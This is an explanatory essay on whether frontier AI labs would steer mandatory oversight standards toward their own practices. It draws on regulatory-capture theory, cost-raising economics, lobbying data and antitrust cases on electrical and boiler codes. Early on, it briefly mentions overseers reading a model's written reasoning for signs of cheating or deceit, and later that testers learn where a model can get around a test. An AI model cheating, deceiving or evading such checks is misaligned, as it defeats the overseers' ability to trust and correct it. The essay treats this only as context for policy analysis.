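# Would frontier AI labs shape mandatory oversight standards around their own practices?

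## What is the worry about labs and oversight standards?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each already tests its models and does some monitoring of how they behave. Until recently, this was largely up to the companies. Governments are now making it a legal requirement, so they have to decide exactly what developers must do, and many of the people who know what is feasible work for the labs. The worry is that the labs will steer the rules toward methods they already use, that newcomers will find those rules harder to meet, and that an oversight method will stay in use after it stops being useful because a rule specifies it.

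An oversight method is any technique for checking or correcting an AI system's behaviour. In training with human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they preferred. In capability testing before release, testers set the model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, to see whether it can do them. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an overseer (a person or a second model) can read these steps for signs of cheating or deceit. In an outside audit, someone who does not work for the lab examines the model, the tests or the company's conduct.

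A lab can use all of these methods at once. But they differ in cost and in what they depend on. For example, reading a model's reasoning only works if the model writes its reasoning out. So it matters which methods a rule requires and in how much detail.

An oversight standard is a written rule, in a law, a code or a technical standard, on how a developer must test, monitor or supervise its models. Standards professionals use "standard" more narrowly. ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, define it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", as quoted by Roberts and Ziosi in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* Statutes and most of what the labs publish do not meet that definition.

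### How a lab's practice becomes a rule

The most direct way to make labs' practices mandatory is a statute. A legislature can require all developers to do what some already do, such as testing for certain dangers before release, or it can require them to comply with a document someone else wrote. The second approach turns a voluntary standard into a legal obligation, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, and spares officials from writing the technical part.

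Europe's arrangement is more roundabout. EU product law sets the goals, and a harmonised standard describes how a manufacturer can meet them. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes the process. The European Commission sends a request to one or more of three private standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Committees of experts, who may come from companies, research institutes or public bodies, draft the text. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers without the company having to prove it.

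Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't use them must show by other means that it meets the law. Gornet and Maxwell judge this so difficult that the standards are in practice close to obligatory. The Commission has requested standards on ten subjects for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. These subjects correspond to the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, and providers of some of these systems can skip an outside assessment if they apply the standards. A separate EU instrument, the Code of Practice of July 2025, covers the general-purpose models that frontier labs make. Providers can use it to show that they meet the Act.

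A stranger kind of rule requires labs to follow their own published frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a lab's document on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a set level of capability. A law can order each large developer to publish one and penalise any developer that departs from its own, so the state enforces a rule that the lab wrote. Such a law doesn't force anyone to adopt a competitor's thresholds, but it does force entrants (developers trying to reach the frontier or to compete with those on it) to produce the same kind of document and to run the kind of company in which that document makes sense.

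Labs' voluntary commitments can also become mandatory standards, because an official who later needs a starting text may borrow from them. Roberts and Ziosi describe a similar pattern already, in which guidance from industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, and from government AI safety institutes, often works much like a formal technical standard without being one.

### The charge

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law-review article, makes the accusation directly in a part on "Big Tech" and regulatory capture. Dickinson argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have every incentive to frame the problem so that the answer is a rule they can easily satisfy. The companies often "promote regulatory standards that mirror their own internal practices" and call these best practices, knowing that competitors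 with different architectures or fewer resources will struggle to comply.

Dickinson offers little evidence about AI labs to support that sentence. He cites a 2023 article by Nylund and Brem on how dominant firms work their own processes into standards and, as a comparison, a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI recommended that the US government ban the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. The letter is a fair example of a lab asking the state to keep out a competitor, but banning DeepSeek would not make OpenAI's own oversight practices mandatory. The longest example in that part of Dickinson's article is about privacy. It concerns California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which, by Dickinson's account, industry groups lobbied to shape rather than kill. Even there, Dickinson declines to accuse anyone of bad faith and adds that lawmakers should not shun industry input.

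### What would count as capture

Regulatory capture means steering regulation toward an industry's interests and away from the public's. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, though he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In *Regulatory Capture*, a 2006 review of the economic literature, Dal Bó defines it broadly as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms" (quoted in Dickinson). His narrower definition covers regulated monopolies that end up manipulating the agencies meant to control them. The broad definition is nearly useless for settling a dispute, because it counts even a lab persuading a regulator to drop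 a badly drafted clause as capture.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. On their test, anyone who alleges capture ought to

- offer a defeasible model of the public interest, that is, a stated account of what the public needs from the regulation, which evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
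- show that the industry acted to bring the shift about, and meant to, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Benefit to the industry is not enough to show capture, since a rule can favour an industry by coincidence, by mistake or as a by-product of serving the public. Motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss give the example of neighbours who witness a bitter argument between a father and son days before somebody murders the father. The argument gives the police reason to investigate the son, but it is not grounds to convict him. Carpenter and Moss are just as strict with an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come round to the railways' view. The letter shows only that one interested lawyer expected the railways to capture the commission, though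 scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that they did. A leaked memo from a lab's policy team would be limited evidence for the same reason.

Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high bar may miss real cases, but they accept that risk because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

For AI, the requirement about the public interest may be the hardest to meet. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and asked what goals the regulation of general-purpose AI should serve. They collected 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in almost every interview. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a workable substitute, which is to judge policy against the statute and count it as capture when special interests move policy away from what the legislature intended. This test suits a technical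 standard or a code that fills in the details of an act, but it doesn't help if the labs shaped the act itself.

Capture also comes in degrees. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture from strong. Suppose a regulation's benefits exceed its costs by enough to make it worth having. Capture is weak if that is still true after subtracting the loss caused by industry influence, and strong if it isn't. So a standard that favors the labs may be worth keeping and repairing, and an accusation of capture does not by itself justify having no rule.

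Capture can also mean weaker rules for everybody rather than stricter rules for rivals. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak or absent regulation than about labs using heavy regulation to shut out competitors. Most also did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews predate the Code of Practice and do not cover it, and none of the interviewees worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models.

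### Four separate claims

With that in hand, the worry about labs comes apart into four claims:

- Labs have influence over the standard.
- The standard matches what labs already do.
- The standard costs entrants more than it costs incumbents.
- The standard fixes one method in place.

None of these implies another. Labs might have a great deal of influence but use it to get a rule laxer than their own practices, rather than one that matches them. A rule that no lab asked for could still ruin a small competitor. A committee with no industry members could choose the best method available at the time and leave everyone stuck with it later.

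Good evidence that a lab influenced a standard would be a change between two drafts that follows the lab's submission and borrows its wording, or minutes that record who proposed a clause. It counts against influence if the labs fought a provision and lost, or if the provision was in the draft before they got involved. Lobbying budgets and meeting logs establish only access. Finding no record of influence is weak evidence that there was none, because Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts technical standards. The channel that experts named most often to Wei and colleagues, in 15 of 17 interviews, was agenda-setting. Influence over which questions officials take up at all is about the hardest kind to document.

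Influence is also not wrong in itself. Reiss (2014) objects to calling a close relationship between regulator and industry "capture" because the label condemns the relationship in advance and hides its benefits. Industry usually has information that nobody else has, Reiss argues, and shares it more readily with a friendly regulator. AI labs plainly do have some information of this kind, such as how their own tests behave on their unreleased models. But the objection does not excuse a lab that used a close relationship with its regulator to get a worse rule.

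Comparing a rule's text with a lab's own document can help show whether the lab's practices shaped the rule. General agreement is weak evidence, since almost any rule about a dangerous product will require testing before sale. An arbitrary threshold or unusual category that the rule shares with one lab's document is stronger evidence, just as shared mistakes are evidence of copied homework. If the rule includes duties that no lab performed before it existed, that is evidence against the claim that it was modeled on lab practices.

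Even if a law exactly matches a lab's practice, the match alone doesn't explain why. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and one lab has run exactly that test for two years. Legislators may have copied the test because it is good, or because they looked for a better one and none existed, or because the lab wanted its own test in the law and got its way. The law's wording would be the same in each case. Finding the reason requires knowing what independent experts thought of the test, what alternatives officials had available, and what the lab asked for and when.

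People have mistaken a decision that suited incumbents for capture before. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast spectrum, which suited the stations already on the air, and the decision later became a classic example of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record. Moss and Carpenter report that the evidence for capture is "essentially zero" and that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the refusal as a way to keep costs down and preserve the quality of existing broadcasts.

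Testing the claim about costs requires figures. The claim is stronger if a large part of the cost of compliance is fixed, for example if a safety team or a suite of tests costs about the same for a developer with fifty employees as for one with five thousand. California's privacy act provides some precedent. The state's official assessment of the act, which Dickinson cites, projected that small firms would bear a disproportionately high share of the compliance costs. The claim is weaker if small developers are exempt, or if compliance costs very little compared with training a frontier model. A public standard might even save newcomers money, because they would not have to develop procedures that took the labs years to work out.

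An unequal burden would still not show that anyone planned it. In 1987, the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace-safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more heavily, and concluded that regulation had become "a predatory device". Carpenter and Moss criticise them for inferring intent from the unequal burden.

Whether a standard has locked in a method only becomes clear over time. Lock-in means that a method persists because switching has become hard, even when a better one exists, so evidence of lock-in has to show that a better method exists. A clear case would be a developer that keeps running an outdated test because the regulator accepts it and a new test would mean proving compliance again. Evidence against lock-in would include rules that set a goal and leave the technique open, or a developer that changes methods without legal trouble.

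The EU's AI Act could entrench a particular method even though it sets requirements and leaves the technique to harmonised standards. If Gornet and Maxwell are right that companies can hardly afford to depart from a harmonised standard, a method written into one could become difficult to replace. Roberts and Ziosi, after 50 interviews with AI standards experts, think bodies such as ISO should keep to well-established problems and leave fast-moving technical specifications to newer and more agile institutions.

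A rule's age alone doesn't show that large firms keep it in place to hold back competitors. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the US cotton-dust standard once they complied with it, and presumed that they liked the barrier it created for newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the many veto points in American politics, or public support would keep such a rule in place just as well.

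## Why would a lab want its own practice made law?

Companies usually lobby against rules that cost them money, so it is odd when one asks for such a rule. The best-known explanation comes from Stigler's 1971 article, which treated regulation as a product that governments supply to industries in exchange for campaign money, jobs for party members and help getting out the vote. As Carrigan and Coglianese summarise the article, an industry can seek four things from the state: subsidies, control over who enters the market, rules that hold back substitute products or favour complementary ones, and fixed prices.

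Subsidies are worth less to an industry than they seem, because it has to share them with any newcomers. Control over entry keeps newcomers out. Regulators did this openly when they required American trucking firms to get approval for new routes. A grandfather clause can do it less openly, by exempting existing firms from a new requirement that later ones must meet.

An oversight standard for AI could keep new competitors out without forbidding anyone from training a model. Suppose that complying takes a testing team and a large set of test tasks, which frontier labs already have and an entrant would have to build. The standard would then work somewhat like a licence fee, and how far it kept entrants out would depend on how much compliance cost.

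Stigler thought that some industries don't get what they want, and that small firms sometimes do better in politics than in the market. He also wrote that an industry may seek regulation or have it "thrust upon it" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). A lab that expects a law whatever it does can still try to influence the rules, and the cheapest rules for it to follow will usually be those closest to its current practice. It therefore has a selfish reason to want that practice made law, even if this wouldn't hurt any rival.

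Stigler's evidence shows how hard it is to establish why a rule exists. He found that in the 1930s, US states tended to set stricter limits on truck weights where railway freight hauls were short and trucks competed most with trains. He took this as a sign that the railways had used the state against a competitor. Carrigan and Coglianese relay Carpenter's objection that states with long hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. A legislature that cared only about road safety might therefore have set the same limits.

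Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute reading of Stigler. One of Peltzman's examples is drug approval, which may protect patients but also favours large firms, because an established company can afford to prove a drug safe and effective far more easily than a small one.

### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a firm can profit from a rule that hurts its competitors, even if the rule also costs the firm something. They compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals quit and then tries to recover the money. Raising rivals' costs requires no such loss. A rival with higher costs cuts its output at once, so the firm can charge more or sell more even if the rival never leaves the market. One of their examples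 is a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The dominant firm's profit is its price minus its average cost, multiplied by the quantity it sells. If the quantity stays the same, then

change in profit = (rise in price − rise in own average cost) × quantity sold.

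So the strategy is profitable if the market price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. Salop and Scheffman present this as a sufficient condition, because the firm can generally increase its profit further by adjusting its output.

Suppose an incumbent sells 100 units, and a new testing rule adds $0.10 to its cost per unit and $1.00 to an entrant's. The entrant cuts back, and the market price rises by $0.50. The incumbent now makes $0.40 more on each unit, or $40 in total, while the entrant makes $0.50 less on each unit it still sells. If the legislature exempts the entrant, the entrant's costs don't change, so the price doesn't either. The incumbent still pays the extra $0.10 on each of its 100 units and loses $10. An incumbent that wants the rule because it raises rivals' costs should therefore care a lot about who is exempt.

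The example assumes that the incumbent keeps selling exactly 100 units and that lobbying is free. It also assumes the size of the price rise, on which the result mostly depends. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the price rises by half of the entrants' extra cost if a small change in price changes buyers' demand and the entrants' supply by equal amounts. If buyers are nine times as responsive as the entrants, the price rises by only $0.10 and the incumbent gains nothing. So a lab whose customers would readily give up AI tools, or switch to a product the rule doesn't cover, would gain little by making its competitors' models more expensive.

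In a later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman allowed for the possibility that the firm is choosing between two regulations rather than between a regulation and none. They also found that the effects on price and on competitors' profits are hard to predict. The price can even fall, or it can rise by enough to more than make up for competitors' higher costs, so that their profits rise too. They remark that in that second case "collusive" may be a better word than "predatory". If several labs back the same rule, it may hurt their customers rather than the labs themselves.

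### When everyone pays the same bill

A rule that treats every company the same can still cost an entrant more per unit than an incumbent. If a testing programme costs $10 however much a company sells, it adds $0.10 to each unit for an incumbent that sells 100 units and $1.00 for an entrant that sells 10.

In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) model an industry in which firms differ in productivity and a regulation can raise both their fixed costs and their costs per unit. If the rule raises every firm's unit costs by the same proportion, prices adjust and profits don't change, so no firm has a reason to lobby for it. But if it raises fixed costs, the least productive firms close, their customers go to the remaining firms, and the largest of these gain more in sales than they spend on compliance. Macedoni and Weinberger predict that large firms will lobby for such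 rules and small firms against them, and that large firms will lobby harder in concentrated industries.

In the model, though, a surviving firm gains only if its productivity exceeds that of the weakest survivor by a certain multiple. Firms just above the survival cut-off earn less. If AI resembles the model, the third or fourth lab might have good reason to oppose a rule that the leader wants. The model also leaves out the effect of regulation on innovation, a large omission for an industry whose products change every few months.

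### What US lobbying reports show

To test the prediction, Macedoni and Weinberger used the reports that lobbyists must file under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act. Of the 2,278,086 reports from 1999 to 2020, they kept the 127,850 that were on any of twelve regulatory subjects and came from companies in Compustat, a database of company accounts.

The forms list what a company lobbied about but often not which side it took. Searching for the word "support" doesn't settle this, because a company may support a resolution that would block a regulation. So the two economists read 3,086 reports containing words such as "support" or "oppose". They could not determine a position in 1,265 of them. In 1,434 of the other 1,821 (79%), the company favoured stricter regulation or opposed weakening it, and in 387 it took the opposite side. The economists then trained two machine-learning classifiers on these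 hand-coded reports, with average accuracies of 81% and 86%, and ran them on the whole set. Each classifier found a position in roughly 34,000 reports, about 97% of them in favour of regulation.

The 97% figure may overstate how often business wants regulation. Macedoni and Weinberger found opposition in 21% of the clear reports they read, but the software found it in about 3% of those it classified. The remaining reports may contain much less opposition, or the classifiers may miss it. Nearly three-quarters of the reports took no clear position, and a company may be more willing to state support than opposition in a public filing. The twelve subjects also include intellectual property and trade remedies, and a company that asks for stronger copyright is asking for protection rather than volunteering to bear a cost.

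Larger firms were more likely to support regulation, but the effect of sales in the 2024 paper is tiny. In Macedoni and Weinberger's preferred comparison, between firms in the same sector and year, a firm with ten times the sales of another was about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support regulation. Market share mattered more. A firm with a market share ten percentage points higher was 2.4 points more likely to support regulation according to one classifier and 1.6 points according to the other. Nearly all the classified reports favoured regulation, so size could make little difference.

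The results changed in a newer version, *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026), which covers just over 20,000 reports and uses large language models to help classify them. In their ProMarket summary, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of sales, with capital held constant, is associated with a 12-point rise in the likelihood of supporting restrictive regulation. Klement, in *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, puts the share of clear reports that support regulation at about two-thirds, a figure probably taken from this version. Estimates of that share have ranged from about 67% to 97%, and the estimated effect of size has grown from negligible to substantial. The direction is the same in both versions and is the more reliable finding.

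Macedoni and Weinberger also checked whether large firms support rules for other reasons, such as to shape them, signal quality or improve their reputation. The link between size and support remained after they accounted for lobbying spending, research intensity and ratings for environmental and social conduct. But lobbying spending is a poor measure of whether a company shaped a rule, which is the main point in dispute about the labs. The reports also stop in 2020, so they don't cover the AI laws that labs have lobbied on since.

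### Moral allies and technical knowledge

A company that wants a rule for profit does better with allies who want it for other reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of coalition "bootleggers and Baptists". In the Independent Institute's summary, Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold it illegally, earned more when legal sellers had to close. The two groups don't have to coordinate or even like each other, and the Baptists give politicians an argument they can make in public.

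Yandle noticed that people often want protection through regulation rather than relief from it. *Bootleggers and Baptists* gives the example of London's thirteenth-century weavers, who got a clause into Magna Carta governing all cloth woven in the realm. According to a passage in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5093* (2025), Yandle concluded that industry and labour want shelter from technological change as well as from competitors. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he called his theory perhaps novel but "crude".

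The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains who might support a rule but not whether the rule is any good. A researcher who fears that a model could help someone build a weapon may be right, even if another company supports the same testing law because its rivals will struggle to comply. Both motives may also exist within one lab. Its safety team could want the law to prevent harm and its finance department could want it to burden rivals, but the company would give only the first reason in its letter to the legislature.

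Companies also influence rules by supplying the technical information that goes into them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls control gained this way information capture. Lowry and Volkova describe how firms offer their expertise to agencies that may lack it, especially while the agencies are drafting rules that affect those firms. Wiedemann argues in *Firm Lobbying in the European Union* that lobbying consists mainly of providing information in the EU, where money plays a smaller part in politics than in the US.

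When only the lab knows how its tests perform, it can answer an official's questions truthfully and still influence the outcome by describing the test it uses in detail and saying little about one it tried and dropped. Long submissions also help the lab, because a university group or small developer without staff to read hundreds of pages of technical comments cannot easily contradict them.

Evidence from finance suggests that such submissions can change rules, and not always for the better. *Comments that Count* examines public companies' letters to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about proposed rules on corporate governance. These letters were more likely than others to be cited in the final rule and to lead to material changes in the direction they asked for, particularly when they sided with management. If the commission made such a change and cited a company's letter in favour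 of it, that company's share price fell abnormally when the rule was released. The commission may have listened to these companies because of their expertise, but investors seem to have thought that the change served the managers who wrote in and not the shareholders.

### Reasons that do not depend on hurting anyone

A lab can also want a rule because it already spends money on safety and its competitors don't. Suppose two labs have similar models, and one spends six weeks testing for dangerous capabilities while the other skips the tests and releases first. If customers can't tell the difference, or if the danger falls mostly on other people, the careful lab loses business. It can accept the loss or cut its testing. Both labs might prefer that both test, but neither wants to be the only one. A law that applies to both solves this problem, but a voluntary promise doesn't, because either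 lab could break the promise when it fell behind.

This is an ordinary argument for regulation, and a self-interested lab can make it honestly. It holds only if the tests reduce harm enough to justify their cost and rivals are skipping them. The careful lab has less to fear from those rivals if business customers insist on evidence of testing before they buy.

The other good reason is experience. People who have run a safety test many times know how often it gives a false alarm, how long it takes and where a model can get around it. A rule written without their help may require something impossible, or something easy that accomplishes nothing. If the rule is based on an existing practice, somebody has also already shown it can be done. But a lab that has used one method for years knows much less about the alternatives.

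A lab's motives are hard to judge because the lab with the best claim to being undercut also has the most to gain from raising rivals' costs. In the invented example, if the incumbent had been running the required tests all along, the rule would add nothing to its costs. It would then gain $50 instead of $40 if the price still rose by $0.50, and any price rise at all would leave it better off. The incumbent could truthfully say that it wanted everyone to meet the standard it had met voluntarily, even if a critic were also right that only its competitors would bear the added costs.

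The undercutting argument supports requiring everyone to do adequate testing, but not requiring everyone to do it the way one lab does. If the incumbent's method costs the entrant $1.00 per unit and another method would give the same protection for $0.30, then making the entrant spend $0.30 is enough to stop it from undercutting the incumbent by neglecting safety. The other $0.70 only puts the entrant at a disadvantage. The case against a lab is therefore strongest when equally good methods exist and the rule it wants excludes them.

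### Telling the motives apart

Both accounts predict that a lab will support a rule based on its own practice, so its support is not evidence for either. The details of what the lab asks for are more informative.

A lab's support for duties it does not yet meet counts in its favour, though not conclusively. For example, a lab that campaigns for compulsory outside audits before it has admitted an auditor is asking the state to raise the lab's own costs. But by Salop and Scheffman's condition, a firm can still profit from a duty that raises its costs if the price rises by more. The lab may also have planned to adopt the practice anyway, or expect the bill to fail. Its support is much better evidence if the duty would clearly cost it more than it would cost its competitors.

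A lab's position on exemptions is another test of whether it wants to burden entrants. If it does, it can be expected to oppose exempting them, because that turned the incumbent's gain of $40 into a loss of $10. Support for an exemption that covers real competitors is therefore good evidence against that motive, but support for one that covers only university projects and tiny start-ups is weak evidence, since they were never going to take the lab's customers. Opposition to exemptions is harder to interpret, because a small developer's model could be as dangerous as a large one's, and a lab that believes this has an honest reason to want it covered.

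A lab that worries rivals will neglect safety should accept a clause that lets developers use any method shown to work as well as its own. It should also be willing to give away its test tasks and tools, which would make compliance cheaper for others. Giving them away is especially hard to reconcile with a plan to raise rivals' costs, because it shrinks the cost difference that the plan depends on. A lab may have security reasons for keeping some tests secret, such as a biological-weapons test whose questions would help an attacker. But those reasons would not cover its whole test suite, and the lab could still share the dangerous parts with a regulator.

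A lab that benefits when officials depend on its knowledge should also be unenthusiastic about public bodies that can run their own tests. If it helps fund or staff such a body, and gives it enough access to dispute the lab's results, it gives up some of that advantage. The access matters because a government institute that can see only what the lab chooses to show it would still have to trust the lab about the rest.

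## Have incumbents done this in other industries?

In two American antitrust cases, established companies used their position in a private standards body against a competitor. Both cases went to trial, so who did what is much better documented than in most accusations of capture. In a third example, bank supervisors let banks calculate their own safety requirements, and economists later measured how the banks used that freedom.

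### Steel companies and plastic conduit

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through a building's walls and floors. In the late 1970s, Allied Tube & Conduit was the largest American producer of steel conduit. Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, made a flexible plastic version. The U.S. Supreme Court decided their dispute in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

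Carlon needed the National Electrical Code to permit plastic conduit. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private organisation, publishes the code and revises it every three years. The NFPA's members include manufacturers, unions, insurers, firefighters and government officials. At the oral argument, Allied's lawyer, Marvin Frankel, told the U.S. Supreme Court that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and 19 more had adopted it with amendments. Insurers, electrical inspectors and private certification laboratories also relied on it, so a product left out of the code was hard to sell even where it was legal.

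Carlon made its proposal in 1978. The NFPA's expert panel first rejected plastic conduit, then approved it in December 1979. The proposal then went to the annual meeting in May 1980, where a simple majority of the members present would decide. The NFPA had about 31,500 members, and anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote.

Allied and other steel companies agreed to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against Carlon. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, according to a joint brief the United States and the Federal Trade Commission filed when the case was on appeal. Frankel said they included executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director, and that the steel companies had 230 votes between them. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 155 of Allied's recruits voted against it, it would have passed by 390 to 239 without them.

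Carlon appealed within the NFPA, lost, and sued in 1981. The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the NFPA's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million, which US antitrust law triples to $11.4 million.

The trial judge threw out the verdict under the Noerr doctrine, named after a 1961 case in which railways had run a deceptive publicity campaign to get laws passed against truckers. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, does not apply to attempts to influence legislation, however selfish. Because so many governments routinely adopted the electrical code, the judge considered the NFPA "akin to a legislature" and gave Allied the same immunity. An appeals court reversed him, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 1988 by seven votes to two.

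Justice Brennan's majority opinion treated the NFPA as a private group with no official authority, even though legislatures copied its work, and noted that some of its members had economic reasons to restrict competition. Allied had helped make the decision inside a private process, rather than campaigning in open politics, where everyone expects partisanship. Allied argued that it had followed the NFPA's rules, but the majority replied that private standards can be expected to help competition only if safeguards stop interested members from biasing them. Following an association's rules could not make its members' conduct lawful if those rules were inadequate.

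The ruling covers only the harm that a standard does in the market "of its own force". Carlon's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, conceded that his client could not claim for sales it lost as a result of governments adopting the code. Allied would have been immune if it had persuaded a state legislature to ban plastic conduit. So US antitrust law gives an entrant little help against a lab that lobbies lawmakers for a self-serving rule, though it may help against labs that vote a competitor's method out of a private standard.

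The steel companies may also have been partly right that plastic conduit was dangerous. Frankel said that both lower courts had accepted that there was scientific evidence of a fire hazard, and Justice Scalia pointed out that the jury had found the defendants believed the hazard was real. The NFPA admitted the product in 1984, but only for buildings of up to three storeys. The result of the 1980 vote might therefore have been defensible on safety grounds, but the vote couldn't show whether it was, because Allied had paid for many of the voters and the experts on the panel had already supported the product.

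Yerman readily agreed that the steel companies could have used accurate data to argue against plastic conduit, even in a joint pamphlet and with a selfish motive. The federal government took a similar view in its brief. A lab that gives a standards committee honest evidence against a competitor's oversight method would be using the committee as intended.

### A boiler company and an unofficial letter

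In the boiler case, nobody had to change the standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). The code requires a device that automatically cuts off a heating boiler's fuel when the water falls to a certain level, because a boiler that fires without enough water can explode. One company, McDonnell & Miller, had dominated the market for these devices for decades.

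Hydrolevel entered that market in the mid-1960s with an electronic cutoff, and some of its models waited briefly before acting. Without the delay, turbulent water in the boiler could make the device switch the fuel on and off rapidly. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for years, switched to Hydrolevel.

McDonnell & Miller's vice president for research, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a teaching case for engineers, tells what he did with that position:

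- In April 1971 James and the company's head of sales, Eugene Mitchell, had dinner at a Chicago hotel with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. Hardin agreed with them that the code ruled out a time delay.
- James drafted a letter asking ASME how to read the clause, and Hardin suggested changes to it. The letter did not mention Hydrolevel.
- ASME's staff passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin answered a question that he had helped to write. He did not consult the rest of the subcommittee, which ASME's rules allowed if the answer was "unofficial".
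- The reply said that a cutoff must operate immediately. It went out on ASME's stationery over the signature of an ASME employee, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter the next year from a former customer and asked ASME to correct it. The full subcommittee met and confirmed part of Hardin's reading. James, by then its chairman, stayed out of the discussion but helped draft a key part of the reply. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually went bankrupt.

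McDonnell & Miller settled Hydrolevel's antitrust claim for $750,000, and Hardin's employer settled for $75,000. ASME refused to settle, arguing that it had gained nothing and that volunteers had acted for their own ends. A jury set the damages at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted $800,000 for the settlements and tripled the rest, for a total of $7.5 million. After the Supreme Court ruled, a second trial on damages produced a lower figure, and the case ended with a payment of $4.75 million.

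The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three. It explained that customers believed the letter because of ASME's reputation for expertise in boiler safety, and that ASME had let its volunteers use that reputation. The majority rejected a rule making standards bodies liable only for actions they had approved, because a body could then avoid liability by not checking what its volunteers did.

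ASME began requiring at least five people, instead of two, to review each interpretation. It also began publishing its answers to unusual questions in a magazine, where previously only the inquirer and the committee had seen them. Staff and committee members had to sign a pledge to follow its conflict-of-interest guidelines. Had these rules existed in 1971, at least three more people would have reviewed Hardin's letter, and Hydrolevel could have read it.

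Someone has to interpret a code, even one as simple as the boiler clause, which specified only that the device should act when the water fell to a certain level. AI standards are likely to contain much vaguer phrases, such as "adequate" testing or "appropriate" monitoring. A developer will ask somebody whether its method qualifies, and an informal answer could ruin a product as easily as the boiler letter did, without appearing in drafting records or lobbying reports.

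### Banks and their own risk models

Bank capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that a bank can lose before its depositors and other lenders are at risk. Banks usually want less of it than regulators do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors, agrees on minimum levels, which governments then write into national law. Under the committee's 1988 accord, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, whether the company was solid or close to failure.

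In 1993 the committee proposed fixed charges for a different risk, losses on traded assets such as shares and bonds. Large banks already measured this risk with value-at-risk models, which use past price movements to estimate a loss that the bank should rarely exceed. If a bank's one-day value at risk is €10 million at 99% confidence, the model predicts a bigger loss on only one trading day in a hundred. The banks objected that the proposed charges were cruder than their models and would force them to run two systems side by side.

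The committee largely gave way. Its 1996 market-risk amendment let a bank use its own model, if the national supervisor approved, to estimate the loss over ten days at 99% confidence. But the bank had to multiply that estimate by at least three, and the multiplier went up if actual losses had exceeded the model's daily prediction five or more times in the past 250 trading days.

Basel II, which the committee published in 2004, applied the same idea to ordinary lending. Banks with approved models could estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. For example, a bank might have a €100 company loan with two and a half years to run, on which it would lose 45% in a default. If the bank estimates the probability of default at 1%, the formula requires about €7.40 of capital. If it estimates 0.5%, the formula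 requires about €5.60, a quarter less. Banks without approved models had to use fixed capital requirements set by the regulators.

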